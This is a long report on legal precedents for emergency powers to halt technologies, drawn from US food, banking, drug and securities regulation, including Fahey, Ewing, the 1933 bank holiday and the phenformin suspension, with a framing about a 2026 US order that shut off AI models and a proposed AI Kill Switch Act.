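# Emergency powers to halt critical technologies: precedents from nuclear, pharmaceutical and financial regulation, and what they imply for AI

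## What an emergency power to halt a technology consists of

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent a letter barring foreign nationals from using two AI models, and to comply, their developer, Anthropic, switched both off for every customer, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, now before the House Homeland Security Committee, would create a standing power to order AI shutdowns, and its sponsor wants it passed before the present Congress ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

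An emergency halt power is legal authority to stop a product, an activity or a market before the ordinary hearing. Governments have used such powers on food, medicines, banks, nuclear reactors and stock trading. An agency must ordinarily give its reasons and hear objections before it withdraws a permission. An emergency power lets the agency act first, and the company gets a hearing to contest the halt after it takes effect (a "post-deprivation hearing").

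### Where an agency gets its power

A US federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute. The statute sets out what the agency may do, to whom, and after which findings. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor* (2022), the Supreme Court put on hold a workplace rule that told 84 million people to get a Covid-19 vaccine or take a weekly test. The Court concluded that the statute behind the rule probably did not allow it, and said Congress must clearly authorize an agency to use a power with such large economic and political effects.

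The chapter on penalties and licences in the Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Manual on the Administrative Procedure Act* (1947), *Section 9—Sanctions and Powers*, treats an implied power as no less usable than an express one, so long as it follows from the framework of the agency's statute. The difference between implied and express powers may not matter much for an order that stops a single plant, but general words in an old statute are now a weak legal basis for an order that stops a whole industry.

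The Administrative Procedure Act, which the manual explains, is the closest thing the United States has to a general code for agencies. President Truman signed it on 11 June 1946. The *Administrative Procedure Act* sourcebook from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, still describes the manual as the principal guide to the act. The act sets default procedures for using powers that other statutes confer, but does not itself give agencies any power over reactors or drugs.

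Three terms defined in the *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives text) come up constantly. A licence is nearly any form of agency permission, including permits, certificates, registrations and approvals, so the term covers both the approval that lets a company sell a drug and the document that lets a utility run a reactor. An order is an agency's final decision in a particular matter, such as whether one company keeps its licence. A rule sets policy for the future, usually for a whole class of companies.

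A suspension is temporary, while a withdrawal or revocation ends the approval or licence. Officials can also ask a company to stop. The request is not binding, but the company has good reason to agree if it knows the agency could order a halt.

### The ordinary way to suspend a licence

By default, under 5 U.S.C. 558(c), the agency must first write to the licence holder and set out the facts or conduct that may justify action. The holder then gets an opportunity, which the 1947 manual calls "another chance", to show that it complies with the law or to start complying. The agency may open proceedings only after that.

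Where the licensing statute calls for a formal hearing, the case then runs much like a trial inside the agency:

1. An administrative law judge, an agency official who hears cases, takes evidence from both sides.
2. Each side submits the findings it wants, with reasons.
3. The judge issues a first decision, and the side that lost files its objections.
4. The head of the agency, or its board, can review the case. The final decision has to give findings and reasons on every material question of fact, law or discretion.
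5. The company can take the result to court. It can also ask for a stay, which puts the order on hold during the review.

While the case is open, nobody with an interest in the outcome may lobby the deciding officials in private about its merits.

A contested case can take months, or years if the courts get involved. Each step has to wait for the one before it, and the act sets no time limit. Congress considered a deadline for licence applications. An early draft would have treated an application as granted unless the agency decided it or scheduled a hearing within 60 days, but *Section 9—Sanctions and Powers* records that later drafts required only "reasonable dispatch". According to the manual, this was because some licences take far longer to judge than others and agencies have unavoidable backlogs.

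The licence normally stays in force throughout this process. The agency can't simply let it expire, either, because if the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal in time, the old licence lasts until the agency has decided. Delay therefore favours the existing operator, which is much less reasonable when the dispute is about a safety defect such as a cracked pipe than when it is about paperwork.

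### The exception for wilful conduct and public safety

Under an exception in section 558(c), the agency can skip the warning if the licence holder broke the rules wilfully, or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". Someone who broke the rules on purpose has no claim to another chance, even if nobody is in danger. The second ground is about urgency, and it applies to careful companies as well as careless ones. According to the manual, it covers situations where immediate cancellation is necessary regardless of the harm to the licence holder. For example, after an aircraft accident, the civil aviation authority may suspend the pilot's licence while it investigates, even though the pilot may turn out to have done nothing wrong.

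Agencies have copied this language into their own rules. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the same two exceptions in a regulation on modifying, suspending and revoking licences.

The exception excuses the agency from giving a warning but does not grant the power to suspend. That power must come from another source, because section 558(b) forbids any sanction or order outside the authority delegated by law. The exception also does not set how soon a hearing must follow or how long a suspension may last. On its face, "public interest" could cover almost anything an agency objects to. The manual's requirement of immediate necessity is the Justice Department's interpretation and does not appear in the statute.

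So the details have to come from more specific laws. Those laws may let an agency issue an immediately effective order, which binds a company even while the company is contesting it.

### Halting a reactor, a drug or a market

Operating a nuclear reactor requires a license. The reactor sits in one place and one company runs it, so the agency knows whom to contact, and inspectors can check that the operator has obeyed an order to shut down. But a reactor still gives off heat after it shuts down, so the operator has to keep cooling it. The region also has to get its electricity elsewhere.

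A drug's approval applies to a product that is already in warehouses, pharmacies and homes by the time a problem appears. Suspending the approval stops new sales, but pills already sold require a recall and a warning to doctors. The halt also poses a medical risk to any patients who may depend on the drug and have no good substitute.

Trading is different again, since a market has no single operator whose conduct is in question. An order suspending trade in a share binds everyone who wants to buy or sell it, including people who don't know about the problem. Because the order doesn't take away their licences, it looks more like a prohibition under the Administrative Procedure Act, which the act lists as a separate sanction, and the "another chance" rule hardly applies. The order also does harm quickly, since an investor who needs cash today cannot sell, and prices may jump when trading reopens.

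These differences affect how long a halt can reasonably last. Owners can keep a reactor idle for months, at great expense, and then restart it, but a market that stays shut that long has mostly stopped functioning as a market.

### The two errors

An agency that has to act before the facts are known may mistakenly halt something safe or fail to halt something dangerous. Reducing the risk of one error usually increases the risk of the other, unless the agency gets better evidence.

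An example with invented figures shows the trade-off. An agency receives a report that a product has a dangerous defect, and estimates a 10% chance that the report is right. A test will settle the question in one month. If the defect is real and the product stays in use for that month, it will cause $5 billion in harm. Halting the product for the month prevents the harm, but costs its maker and users $200 million whether or not the defect is real.

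Leaving the product alone has an expected cost of 10% of $5 billion, or $500 million. Halting it costs $200 million. The agency should halt it, even though the test will clear the product nine times out of ten. The break-even probability is 4%, since 4% of $5 billion is $200 million.

The wording of the law can change that figure a lot. If the agency could stop only the riskiest uses, at a cost of $50 million, and still prevent all of the harm, a halt would be worthwhile at anything above 1%. But if the agency had to halt every use, and the law set no deadline for the product's return, a product that passed the test might stay off the market for another five months. That would cost a further $1 billion in the 90% of cases where the product is safe, or $900 million on average. The expected cost of halting would rise to $1.1 billion, and the agency would do better to leave the product alone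 and wait for the test.

In real cases, the agency and the company will dispute the 10%. An average is also a poor guide to harms that are irreversible or have no obvious upper limit. And a halt can do damage beyond lost sales. The drafters of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) recognised this by telling the responsible official to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

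A failure to halt a dangerous product is easier to notice than a mistaken halt. If the product stays in use, the harm eventually shows up, and people ask why the agency did nothing. A mistaken halt can be hard to prove, because a justified halt also results in no accident. This probably pushes officials towards halting too much. The company pushes the other way, since it knows exactly what the halt is costing it and has lawyers to contest it.

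### Seven questions to ask of any halt

Halt powers vary considerably in wording, and a power's name is a poor guide to how it works. The following questions provide a way to compare them.

1. Who decides? It may be a single official, the head of an agency or a board that has to vote. In the case of a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount, nobody decides on the day. The decision was made when the rule was written.

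2. On what trigger? The trigger is the finding of fact that the law requires before a halt. It can be an event, such as an aircraft accident, or a prediction, such as the "imminent hazard" that US drug law requires for suspending an approval at once. An event is easier to verify, but a law that waits for one gives no protection against the first accident. Some powers have hardly any trigger. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, counted 136 statutory powers that become available in a national emergency, and its *A Guide to Emergency Powers and Their Use* (2018) found that 96 of them need nothing beyond the president's signature on the declaration.

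3. With what evidence? The trigger settles what must be true, and this question is about how sure the agency has to be. It also matters whether the company gets to see the evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the June letter gave no specifics about the security concern behind it.

4. How narrow can the order be? The aviation authority in the 1947 example could ground one pilot and leave the airline flying. An agency whose only choice is between everything and nothing will either overreach or hesitate.

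5. How long does it last? Some halts expire on a fixed date and others run until somebody lifts them. An expiry date means little if renewal is easy. National emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them, yet the Brennan Center found in 2019 that those which had ended had lasted 9.6 years on average.

6. Who reviews it, and when? The reviewer may be the official who gave the order, a separate board or a court. Timing counts for as much as independence here, because a company that wins in court after two years offline may have no customers left. It also matters whether the reviewer can grant a stay in the meantime.

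7. What allows a restart? Restart conditions are what must be shown before the halted activity may resume. They can be specific, like replacing a faulty valve, or as open as satisfying the agency that the product is safe. They also settle who has to do the proving. Where the law has none, the decision usually falls to the official who ordered the halt, who will get the blame for any accident after a restart and very little blame for waiting another month.

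## 1906 to 1950: food seizures, the bank holiday and the rule that a hearing may come later

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government to take anyone's property "without due process of law", and the Fourteenth puts the same limit on states and cities. Companies have long argued that due process requires the government to hold a hearing before it orders a halt. Between 1908 and 1950 the Supreme Court rejected that argument three times, in cases about poultry, a savings association and a vitamin supplement.

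### Forty-seven barrels of poultry

On 2 October 1906, health inspectors went to a cold storage warehouse in Chicago and demanded 47 barrels of poultry, which they said had gone putrid. A city ordinance required inspectors to seize and destroy unfit food at once, with no notice or hearing. The warehouse company, which was keeping the poultry for a wholesale dealer, refused to hand it over. By the company's account, the inspectors then stopped its entire business and threatened to arrest anyone who moved anything in or out of the warehouse, which held about $2 million of goods.

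The dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908). The company accepted that a city may destroy rotten food, but wanted a hearing first. It argued that there was no emergency because the poultry would keep in cold storage for three months. It also pointed out that destroying the poultry would destroy the evidence, so an owner who sued afterwards could never prove the meat had been good.

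The Court sided with the city, with only Justice Brewer dissenting. Justice Peckham reasoned that if a hearing had to come first, somebody would have to guard the food until the hearing ended, and the guard might fail. He left it largely to the legislature to decide whether to require a hearing beforehand.

On the evidence, Peckham answered that the inspectors' finding bound nobody. The owner could sue the officials who had destroyed the goods, and they would lose unless they proved to a jury that the food was unfit. Officials who lost could have to pay damages themselves. He relied partly on a Massachusetts case about a horse that officials had killed on suspicion of glanders, a contagious disease. The state court had said that a statute could leave such officials to act "at their peril".

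The case ended before any trial of the facts, so the justices never found out whether the poultry was rotten. They said that stopping the whole warehouse's business seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", but the company had dropped that complaint to get a ruling on the main question. The case is therefore strong authority for seizing a dangerous product, but it did not settle whether officials may also close the business that holds it.

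### Elixir Sulfanilamide

In 1937 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had less power over poisonous medicine than Chicago's inspectors had over chicken. Its statute limited it, rather than the Constitution. The federal Food and Drugs Act of 1906 covered false labels but did not prohibit the sale of dangerous or untested drugs (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*).

Sulfanilamide was useful against streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported demand for a liquid version. The company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and began shipping it in early September. Diethylene glycol destroys the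 kidneys, and the product killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

The FDA heard about the deaths on 14 October. Its inspectors found that Massengill had already sent telegrams to more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors asking for the product back, without mentioning that it was lethal. At the FDA's insistence, the firm sent a second round of telegrams warning that the product might be dangerous to life. The FDA had requested this halt, not ordered it, and still had to find the bottles.

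Nearly all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists joined the search, along with state and local officials. They went through shipping records and sales slips, including 20,000 in one establishment, and tracked down the firm's 200 salesmen. One salesman in Texas talked only after state authorities jailed him. Some druggists had sold the elixir without a prescription to people whose names they didn't know. A woman in East St. Louis said she had destroyed her bottle, but under further questioning she said she had thrown it out of the window, and the inspector found it unbroken in the alley. Of the 240 gallons that Massengill had made and distributed, the searchers recovered 234 gallons and a pint, and patients had drunk the rest.

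The government made 25 seizures under federal law, all for misbranding. The FDA argued that the word "elixir" implied a solution containing alcohol, and Massengill's product had none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no case. The commissioner, Walter Campbell, complained of having to proceed on a "technical and trivial charge". Ballentine thinks many more people would probably have died without that charge, but this is hard to check. Massengill had sent out 633 shipments, so publicity and legwork must have accounted for much of the recovery, although reluctant druggists may have cooperated sooner knowing that a seizure could follow.

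Congress had been arguing for years about replacing the 1906 act, and the deaths hastened passage of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. The new act required a maker to have an effective application on file before selling a new drug, and the agency could refuse the application or suspend it later. The government could seize a new drug that lacked one, regardless of how it was labeled. It also no longer had to show an intent to defraud to prove misbranding, according to the FDA's history of the act. Until Congress added a faster route in 1962, the agency had to hold a hearing before suspending an application.

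### The bank holiday, day by day

Four years before the elixir, President Roosevelt had halted the entire banking industry on much weaker legal authority. The trouble started on 14 February 1933, when the governor of Michigan closed every bank in the state to prevent the failure of one Detroit trust company. Silber (2009), in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, describes how this closure caused the panic it was supposed to prevent. Depositors elsewhere took it as proof that banks were unsafe, and between 8 February and 8 March the cash held by the public rose by $1.78 billion, to $7.25 billion.

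Other states then closed or restricted their own banks. New York's big clearing house banks were in good condition and joined the request for a state holiday only reluctantly, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. By the evening of Saturday 4 March, the day Roosevelt took office, an Associated Press list showed banks closed in 28 states and restricted in all the others.

On Sunday 5 March, Roosevelt called Congress into special session for the following Thursday. At 1 a.m. on Monday, 36 hours after taking the oath and before Congress had met, he ordered all banking transactions to stop, as Jabaily recounts in *Bank Holiday of 1933*. Roosevelt's *Proclamation 2039* (1933) barred banks from paying out deposits, making loans or doing "any other banking business whatsoever" until the end of Thursday 9 March, though the Treasury secretary could permit exceptions. It quoted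 penalties of up to $10,000 and ten years in prison.

Roosevelt cited section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 as his authority. That section let the president regulate or prohibit foreign exchange transactions and the export or hoarding of gold, silver and currency. Using it to close every bank in the country required a broad reading. The larger problem was that the United States was at peace and, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Emergency Powers* (1996) points out, the act seemed to apply only in wartime.

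Congress met on 9 March and passed the Emergency Banking Act the same day. The act extended section 5(b) to any national emergency that the president declared, and it "approved and confirmed" whatever he had done under that section since 4 March. It also let officials put a conservator, a temporary manager, in charge of a bank with impaired assets, and it let a federal lending agency buy shares in banks that needed capital. The twelve regional Federal Reserve Banks could issue emergency currency that was backed by a bank's assets and not backed by gold.

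That day the holiday lost its end date. Roosevelt's *Proclamation 2040* (1933) continued it "until further proclamation by the President".

On Friday Roosevelt signed an executive order authorising the Treasury to let banks reopen. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis sent the order on to its district in *Banking Holiday of 1933* (1933). On Saturday the Treasury secretary passed on Roosevelt's promise to ask Congress to cover any losses the Federal Reserve Banks made on their emergency loans. On Sunday evening the president explained the plan on the radio. Banks that the Treasury had found sound would open on Monday 13 March in the twelve cities with a Federal Reserve Bank, on Tuesday in cities with a recognised clearing house, and from Wednesday in smaller places.

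The order had closed sound and unsound banks alike, without a finding against any of them, and each bank now needed the government's permission to reopen. According to *Fighting "Fear Itself"* (2025), nearly 11,000 of more than 18,000 commercial banks were open five days after the holiday ended, and nearly 4,000 never reopened or had to reorganise. Roosevelt had announced a four-day halt, but for depositors at those banks it lasted months or became permanent.

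### Did it work?

Depositors queued to put their money back. By the end of March they had returned $1.18 billion, about two thirds of what they had withdrawn since early February. The stock exchange, which had closed along with the banks, reopened on 15 March, and the Dow Jones average rose 15.34% that day. Silber tested whether a jump of that size could be ordinary variation after a long closure. In the preceding months the average typically moved about 2.5% a day, which implies a typical movement of about 7% over the eight missed trading days. The actual rise was about twice that, just enough to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

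Silber thinks the emergency currency was decisive in restoring confidence, because it meant that a reopened bank could pay every depositor who asked. He does not credit the pause itself, since an earlier pause in Michigan had undermined confidence. The radio address worked because the emergency currency backed it up. Newspapers reported that bankers described the currency as a guarantee of deposits in all but name.

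Temin and Wigmore (1990) reject this account. They attribute the recovery in share prices to Roosevelt's later commitment to inflation and a cheaper dollar, and say the markets were quiet during his first month. Silber replies that they overlooked the jump on 15 March. But we can't tell from one day's prices how much of that jump was due to the reopening and how much to other events while the exchange was shut, and newspapers at the time also credited a bill to cut federal spending. The returning cash is better evidence because it shows what depositors did with their own money within days.

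The weakest part of the plan was the examination of the banks. Wigmore had written earlier that officials had no standards for judging which banks should reopen and lacked current information on them. Silber largely agrees that nobody could have checked thousands of banks in a week. If he is right about the guarantee, the reopening could succeed anyway, because depositors no longer had to rely on the examiners' judgment.

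### Approval after the fact

The courts mostly accepted what Congress had done. A federal appeals court held in 1939 that closing the banks was a reasonable step and that the statutes authorised it. In *United States v. Briddle* (1962), a district court in California held more precisely that the 1917 act had not authorised the holiday, but that Congress's approval cured the defect. According to case notes reproduced by DrugSense, another ruling upheld a foreclosure sale that a bank held on the day of the proclamation, reasoning that the president had lacked authority.

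This worked because Congress was ready to act within four days. A president who relies on later approval risks not getting it, and in the meantime nobody can be sure whether the order binds them.

The enlarged power also outlasted the crisis by decades. Presidents used section 5(b) for sanctions on North Korea, Cuba, China and North Vietnam. Congress did not restrict it to wartime again until 1977, when it replaced the peacetime power with a law aimed at threats from abroad. The Congressional Research Service records that the Treasury formally cancelled the 1933 proclamations in 1982.

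### A savings association and a vitamin supplement

This left open whether a regulator could take over a single financial institution before hearing its side. On 20 May 1946 federal regulators put a conservator in charge of the Long Beach Federal Savings and Loan Association in California without notice or a hearing. They later issued charges that included falsified records and a director's removal of a $50,000 cashier's cheque during an examination. Shareholders sued, alleging malice. A lower court removed the conservator, reinstated the old management and prohibited the regulators from holding the hearing they had offered.

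The U.S. Supreme Court reversed all of this in *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947). Justice Robert Jackson called the procedure "drastic" but accepted it because a bank's credit would not survive a public investigation. Depositors withdraw their money when they hear that regulators are considering a takeover, so the hearing itself may ruin the bank.

Jackson relied heavily on the long history of bank supervision, in which summary takeovers were customary. He also held that an association that had accepted a federal charter could not attack the conditions attached to it. Both points make the case harder to apply to an industry with no such history and no charter. He left open the possibility of a remedy if regulators destroyed an institution's credit "maliciously, wantonly, and without cause".

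Three years later the justices considered Nutrilite, a harmless food supplement made from alfalfa, watercress, parsley and synthetic vitamins. Salesmen promoted it with a booklet. An early version said Nutrilite had cured or greatly helped dozens of ailments, from ulcers to "worry over small things". The distributor toned the booklet down several times, but the FDA found the new versions misleading too. Between September and December 1948 the government made eleven seizures in different parts of the country.

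Each seizure began a libel, a court case against the goods themselves, which the owner could contest before a jury. The 1938 act normally allowed only one case at a time over the same alleged misbranding. But the government could bring many at once if the agency found, without a hearing, probable cause to believe that the product was dangerous, or that its label was fraudulent or materially misleading.

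In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld seizures made on an agency's finding without a prior hearing. Justice Douglas compared the finding to a grand jury indictment, which can also ruin someone before trial. Where only property is at stake, he wrote, due process requires "at some stage an opportunity for a hearing and a judicial determination". The trials over the seized goods met that requirement, and the distributor could ask to combine them into one. The seizures were lawful even though Nutrilite was harmless, because Congress could decide that false hopes of a cure also injure the public. A court also could not stop the seizures while it examined the agency's reasons, because that would prevent the quick action Congress wanted.

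Jackson, who had written the *Fahey* opinion, dissented. The trial court had heard evidence that filled 1,500 pages and concluded that the government meant the seizures and publicity to damage the business before any case came to trial. It found no emergency, since the product had been on sale for years with the agency's knowledge. The majority did not address those findings. Jackson was willing to assume that the statute was valid, but he objected that officials had misused it and that there might be little business left to save by the time a court heard the company. Justice Frankfurter agreed that the company should have the chance to prove an abuse, even though such claims would rarely succeed.

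### What the rule permits now

Later rulings replaced Douglas's "at some stage" with something more demanding. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) concerned a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped before giving him an oral hearing. The Supreme Court weighed three factors:

1. how much the loss matters to the person who suffers it
2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help
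3. the government's interest, including the cost and delay of the extra safeguard.

Eldridge lost, partly because the decision rested on medical reports that the Court considered fairly reliable, and partly because he would get back pay if he won later. In an emergency halt the third factor usually dominates, because delay endangers the public.

*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) applied the same thinking to surface mines. Federal inspectors could order a mine to stop at once if it put the public in immediate danger or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. The Court found those triggers specific enough. Mine operators could ask for temporary relief, and the Interior Department had to answer within five days. The Court added that one mistaken order would not make the procedure unconstitutional.

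In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court considered how long a hearing could be delayed. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, had suspended a bank president after a grand jury indicted him. The law entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of requesting one and a decision within another 60. The Court accepted the 90 days, noting that the indictment was independent evidence that the suspension had some basis. But it said that delay becomes unconstitutional at some point, which depends on the harm the delay causes, the reason for it and the chance that the first decision was wrong.

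So a legislature may let officials halt a product or a business before a hearing, if the danger is urgent and a real hearing follows soon enough. The officials still need a statute that gives them the power, as the FDA found in 1937. *Ewing* also concerns only property. Orders that restrict liberty or speech raise constitutional questions that these cases don't resolve.

Jackson's worry remains, because a company that wins its hearing has no guarantee of recovering most of its loss, as Eldridge would have through back pay. In 1908 the owner could sue for damages, and officials had to justify themselves to a jury, but later law has given officials wide immunity from such suits. The hearing can also be long delayed, and not always by the government. In 1946 the Long Beach shareholders themselves got the injunction that blocked the regulators' hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court was still turning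 away appeals in *Mallonee v. Fahey* (1954), nearly eight years after the conservator took over.

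## 1962 to 1980: the imminent hazard clause in drug law and time limits on trading suspensions

After *Ewing*, companies were unlikely to persuade a court that the Constitution guarantees a hearing before every halt. Most disputes in the next thirty years were about what statutes required officials to find before acting and how long a halt could legally last.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

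The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in 1957. Doctors in dozens of countries prescribed it, often to pregnant women with morning sickness, and it harmed around 10,000 children. By November 1961 doctors in West Germany and Australia had linked it to missing or shortened limbs in newborns, and Grünenthal took it off the market.

Very few of them were American. The William S. Merrell Company had applied to the FDA in September 1960 to sell thalidomide in the United States. Under the 1938 act, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer, kept asking for better safety data, which restarted the 60 days each time, and Merrell gave up in March 1962. Meanwhile the company had handed out more than two million tablets to over 1,000 doctors as a trial, which the law then barely regulated.

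Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill, which began as an attack on high prices, was in trouble until newspapers reported Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress passed it that October. The amendments ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that a new drug works as well as that it is safe. The imminent hazard clause also gave the government a fast way to suspend an approval.

The clause would have made no difference to thalidomide in the United States, because the FDA never approved the drug and so had no approval to suspend. But a less stubborn reviewer might have approved a similar drug. Without the clause, the FDA would then have had to hold a hearing before suspending the approval.

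### What the clause requires

Congress added the imminent hazard clause to section 505(e) of the 1938 drug act, *P.L. 75–717* (1938), codified at 21 U.S.C. 355(e). The clause lets the secretary of the health department suspend a drug's approval "immediately" on finding "an imminent hazard to the public health". The maker then gets prompt notice and the opportunity for an expedited hearing.

The clause does not define "imminent hazard", set a deadline for the hearing, or limit how long the suspension may last. The FDA's current regulation, *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application* in the online federal code (eCFR), provides for the expedited hearing "promptly" but is otherwise about as vague. Another eCFR rule extends a suspension to generic copies of the drug for as long as the original is suspended.

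Only the secretary, or the acting secretary in the secretary's absence, can use the power, and the clause forbids them to delegate it. This is unusual, because the secretary's other functions under the drug act are delegated to the FDA commissioner, according to the FDA's delegation rules in *Title 21--Food and Drugs*. So the FDA, which has the doctors and statisticians, can recommend an emergency suspension but can't order one.

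Congress seems to have wanted the power to be difficult to use. A 1962 Senate committee report reserved it for "the exceptional case of an emergency" that the secretary could not correct by other means. The record of the Senate debate described it as a power for "the most extreme conditions". Neither statement explains the ban on delegation, but the ban is consistent with both. A cabinet member answers to the president and Congress for a decision that may ruin a company, and can't blame it on a subordinate.

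### Phenformin

Nobody used the clause for its first 15 years. In 1977 the Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, asked for it to be used to end sales of phenformin. Phenformin was a pill that lowered blood sugar in adults with diabetes who didn't depend on insulin and couldn't or wouldn't eat less. It let them put off insulin injections. In some patients it also caused lactic acidosis, a build-up of lactic acid in the blood that killed about half of those who developed it.

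Doctors had reported this association by 1959, according to *Metformin myths misunderstandings and lessons from history*, but the report attracted little interest. By the time of the petition, Norway and Canada had ended sales, and several diabetes clinics at major US hospitals had stopped using the drug. In October 1976 an FDA advisory committee voted unanimously to remove it from the market. The manufacturers changed the label in January 1977 and argued that the new warnings would reduce the number of cases.

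The Health Research Group sent its petition on 22 April 1977 to Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, who passed it to the FDA a week later. On 6 May the FDA's Bureau of Drugs started ordinary withdrawal proceedings, with hearings due to begin in October. On 13 May the agency held a public hearing on whether to use the emergency power in the meantime, at which the manufacturers and several medical associations spoke. The commissioner sent Califano his analysis in June and another in July, and Califano signed the suspension on 25 July, three months after the petition.

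The Bureau of Drugs had estimated how many people phenformin was killing, using manufacturers' data, foreign research and reports from US hospitals. *Forsham v. Califano* (1977), the ruling of the federal district court in Washington on the suspension, sets out the figures:

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of lactic acidosis per 1,000 users per year | 0.25 | 4 |
| Deaths per 1,000 users per year | 0.125 | 2 |
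| Deaths per month in the United States | 4 | 60 |

The death rates and the monthly totals together imply about 370,000 users. Even by the low estimate, phenformin was about five times as deadly as other widely used drugs known to kill some patients who take them properly, and by the high estimate it was 80 times as deadly. Califano expected the ordinary proceedings to take another six to twelve months, during which phenformin might kill between 10 and 700 people.

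That is a huge range. At the low end, a suspension would save about ten lives but disrupt treatment for hundreds of thousands of people. The estimates could still support a decision without being precise, provided most patients had a safer alternative.

Califano considered five things in deciding whether the hazard was imminent:

1. how severe the harm could be while ordinary proceedings ran their course
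2. how likely the drug was to cause that harm in the meantime
3. the risk to current patients of losing the drug at once, given the other treatments available and the time needed to switch
4. how likely the ordinary proceedings were to end in withdrawal anyway
5. whether there was another way to protect the public.

The third item requires the secretary to consider the harm that the halt would cause. The fourth is meant to prevent emergency orders that the government can't later defend at a full hearing.

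Although the main attraction of the emergency power was its speed, Califano allowed 90 days, until 23 October, for doctors to move patients to other treatments before sales stopped. He also proposed a voluntary scheme to keep supplying the small number of patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks. On the Bureau's figures, phenformin would kill between 12 and 180 people in three months if use did not change. Use presumably fell quickly once doctors heard about the order, so the delay probably led to fewer deaths than those figures imply.

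### *Forsham v. Califano*

Seven doctors and six patients sued to keep the drug on sale. They argued that "imminent hazard" means a crisis, and that this wasn't one. The government had held much of the data for a long time, and Califano had taken three months to decide and then allowed sales to continue for three more.

On 21 October, two days before sales were due to end, Judge Corcoran refused to block the order. He rejected the "crisis" reading and borrowed a test from cases about a similar clause in pesticide law. Under that test, a hazard is imminent if there is a "substantial likelihood that serious harm will be experienced" before the ordinary process can realistically finish.

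This makes imminence depend on how long an ordinary hearing would take. A drug that kills ten people a month isn't much of an emergency if the agency can hold a hearing next week, but it is one if the hearing will take a year. An agency with slow procedures can therefore justify skipping them more easily. The FDA's own regulation was consistent with this view of imminence, allowing officials to declare an imminent hazard at any point in the chain of events leading to harm, before anyone had suffered the final injury.

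On the age of the data, Corcoran accepted the FDA's explanation that it had worked out the size of the risk only when it re-examined everything after the May hearing. He also thought it reasonable for Califano to doubt that new labels would cut use fast enough. He called use of the emergency power "peculiarly one of judgment", quoting *American Public Health Association v. Veneman* (1972), an earlier ruling of the same court. Disagreement among respectable scientists did not make the decision arbitrary.

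Corcoran thought the statute permitted the 90 days and the supply scheme, because it says the secretary "may" suspend an approval immediately and he did not think Congress had meant to allow only abrupt and total halts. Four of the plaintiffs had testified in May and three more had sent written comments, which weakened their complaint about the lack of a hearing.

The ruling has limits as a precedent. Corcoran was deciding only whether to block the order while the case went on, and he asked whether Califano had a rational basis for it, not whether Califano was right. He also refused the government's request for final judgment without a trial, because the two sides still disagreed about important facts. He noted that the suspension might prove arbitrary if the plaintiffs later showed that the Bureau's calculations had no foundation.

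The ordinary proceedings took 18 months, well beyond Califano's estimate, and ended in a permanent withdrawal in November 1978. In *Lactic acidosis induced by phenformin is still a public health problem*, Enia, Garozzo and Zoccali (1997) found that North American journals had since published only sporadic cases, in patients who had got the drug abroad. They wrote from Italy, where doctors were still seeing cases. The contrast suggests that removing the drug worked, but it doesn't show how much was due to the emergency order and how much to the withdrawal that followed.

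### One use in six decades

*The trials and tribulations of the University Group Diabetes Program*, a history of a large diabetes trial that had dropped phenformin because of ill effects, calls phenformin the "first and only" drug that the government has removed under the imminent hazard clause. The government seems to have removed no other drug this way since. Consumer groups have asked for similar action on other drugs without success. Public Citizen, for example, petitioned against the painkiller propoxyphene in 1978, but the drug stayed on sale until November 2010.

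One explanation for the clause's rare use is that it works as Congress intended, and real emergencies of this kind are uncommon. Another is that the power cannot be delegated, so the FDA has to persuade a cabinet secretary who has many other concerns and little to gain from a fight with a drug company. The FDA also needs evidence that will hold up at the hearing afterwards. By the time it has evidence that strong, the ordinary withdrawal process may look almost as attractive.

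Companies also tend to withdraw a drug before the government invokes the clause. A maker that expects to lose has good reason to comply when the FDA asks, because a public finding of imminent hazard would hurt its reputation and its position in lawsuits. The clause may therefore have had more influence than its single use suggests, but nobody can count the withdrawals it prompted.

### Ten days at a time

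The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, had a much easier test to meet. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, it could suspend trading in a security for up to ten days if, "in its opinion", this was needed to protect investors and the public. The SEC did not have to hold a hearing, give notice or make detailed findings.

On 29 November 1973 the SEC suspended trading in Canadian Javelin, a company that had apparently issued false and misleading press releases. It renewed the suspension every ten days until 26 January 1975. Trading then resumed for three months. After the Royal Canadian Mounted Police began investigating alleged manipulation of the shares, the SEC issued 37 consecutive orders suspending trading from 29 April 1975 to 2 May 1976.

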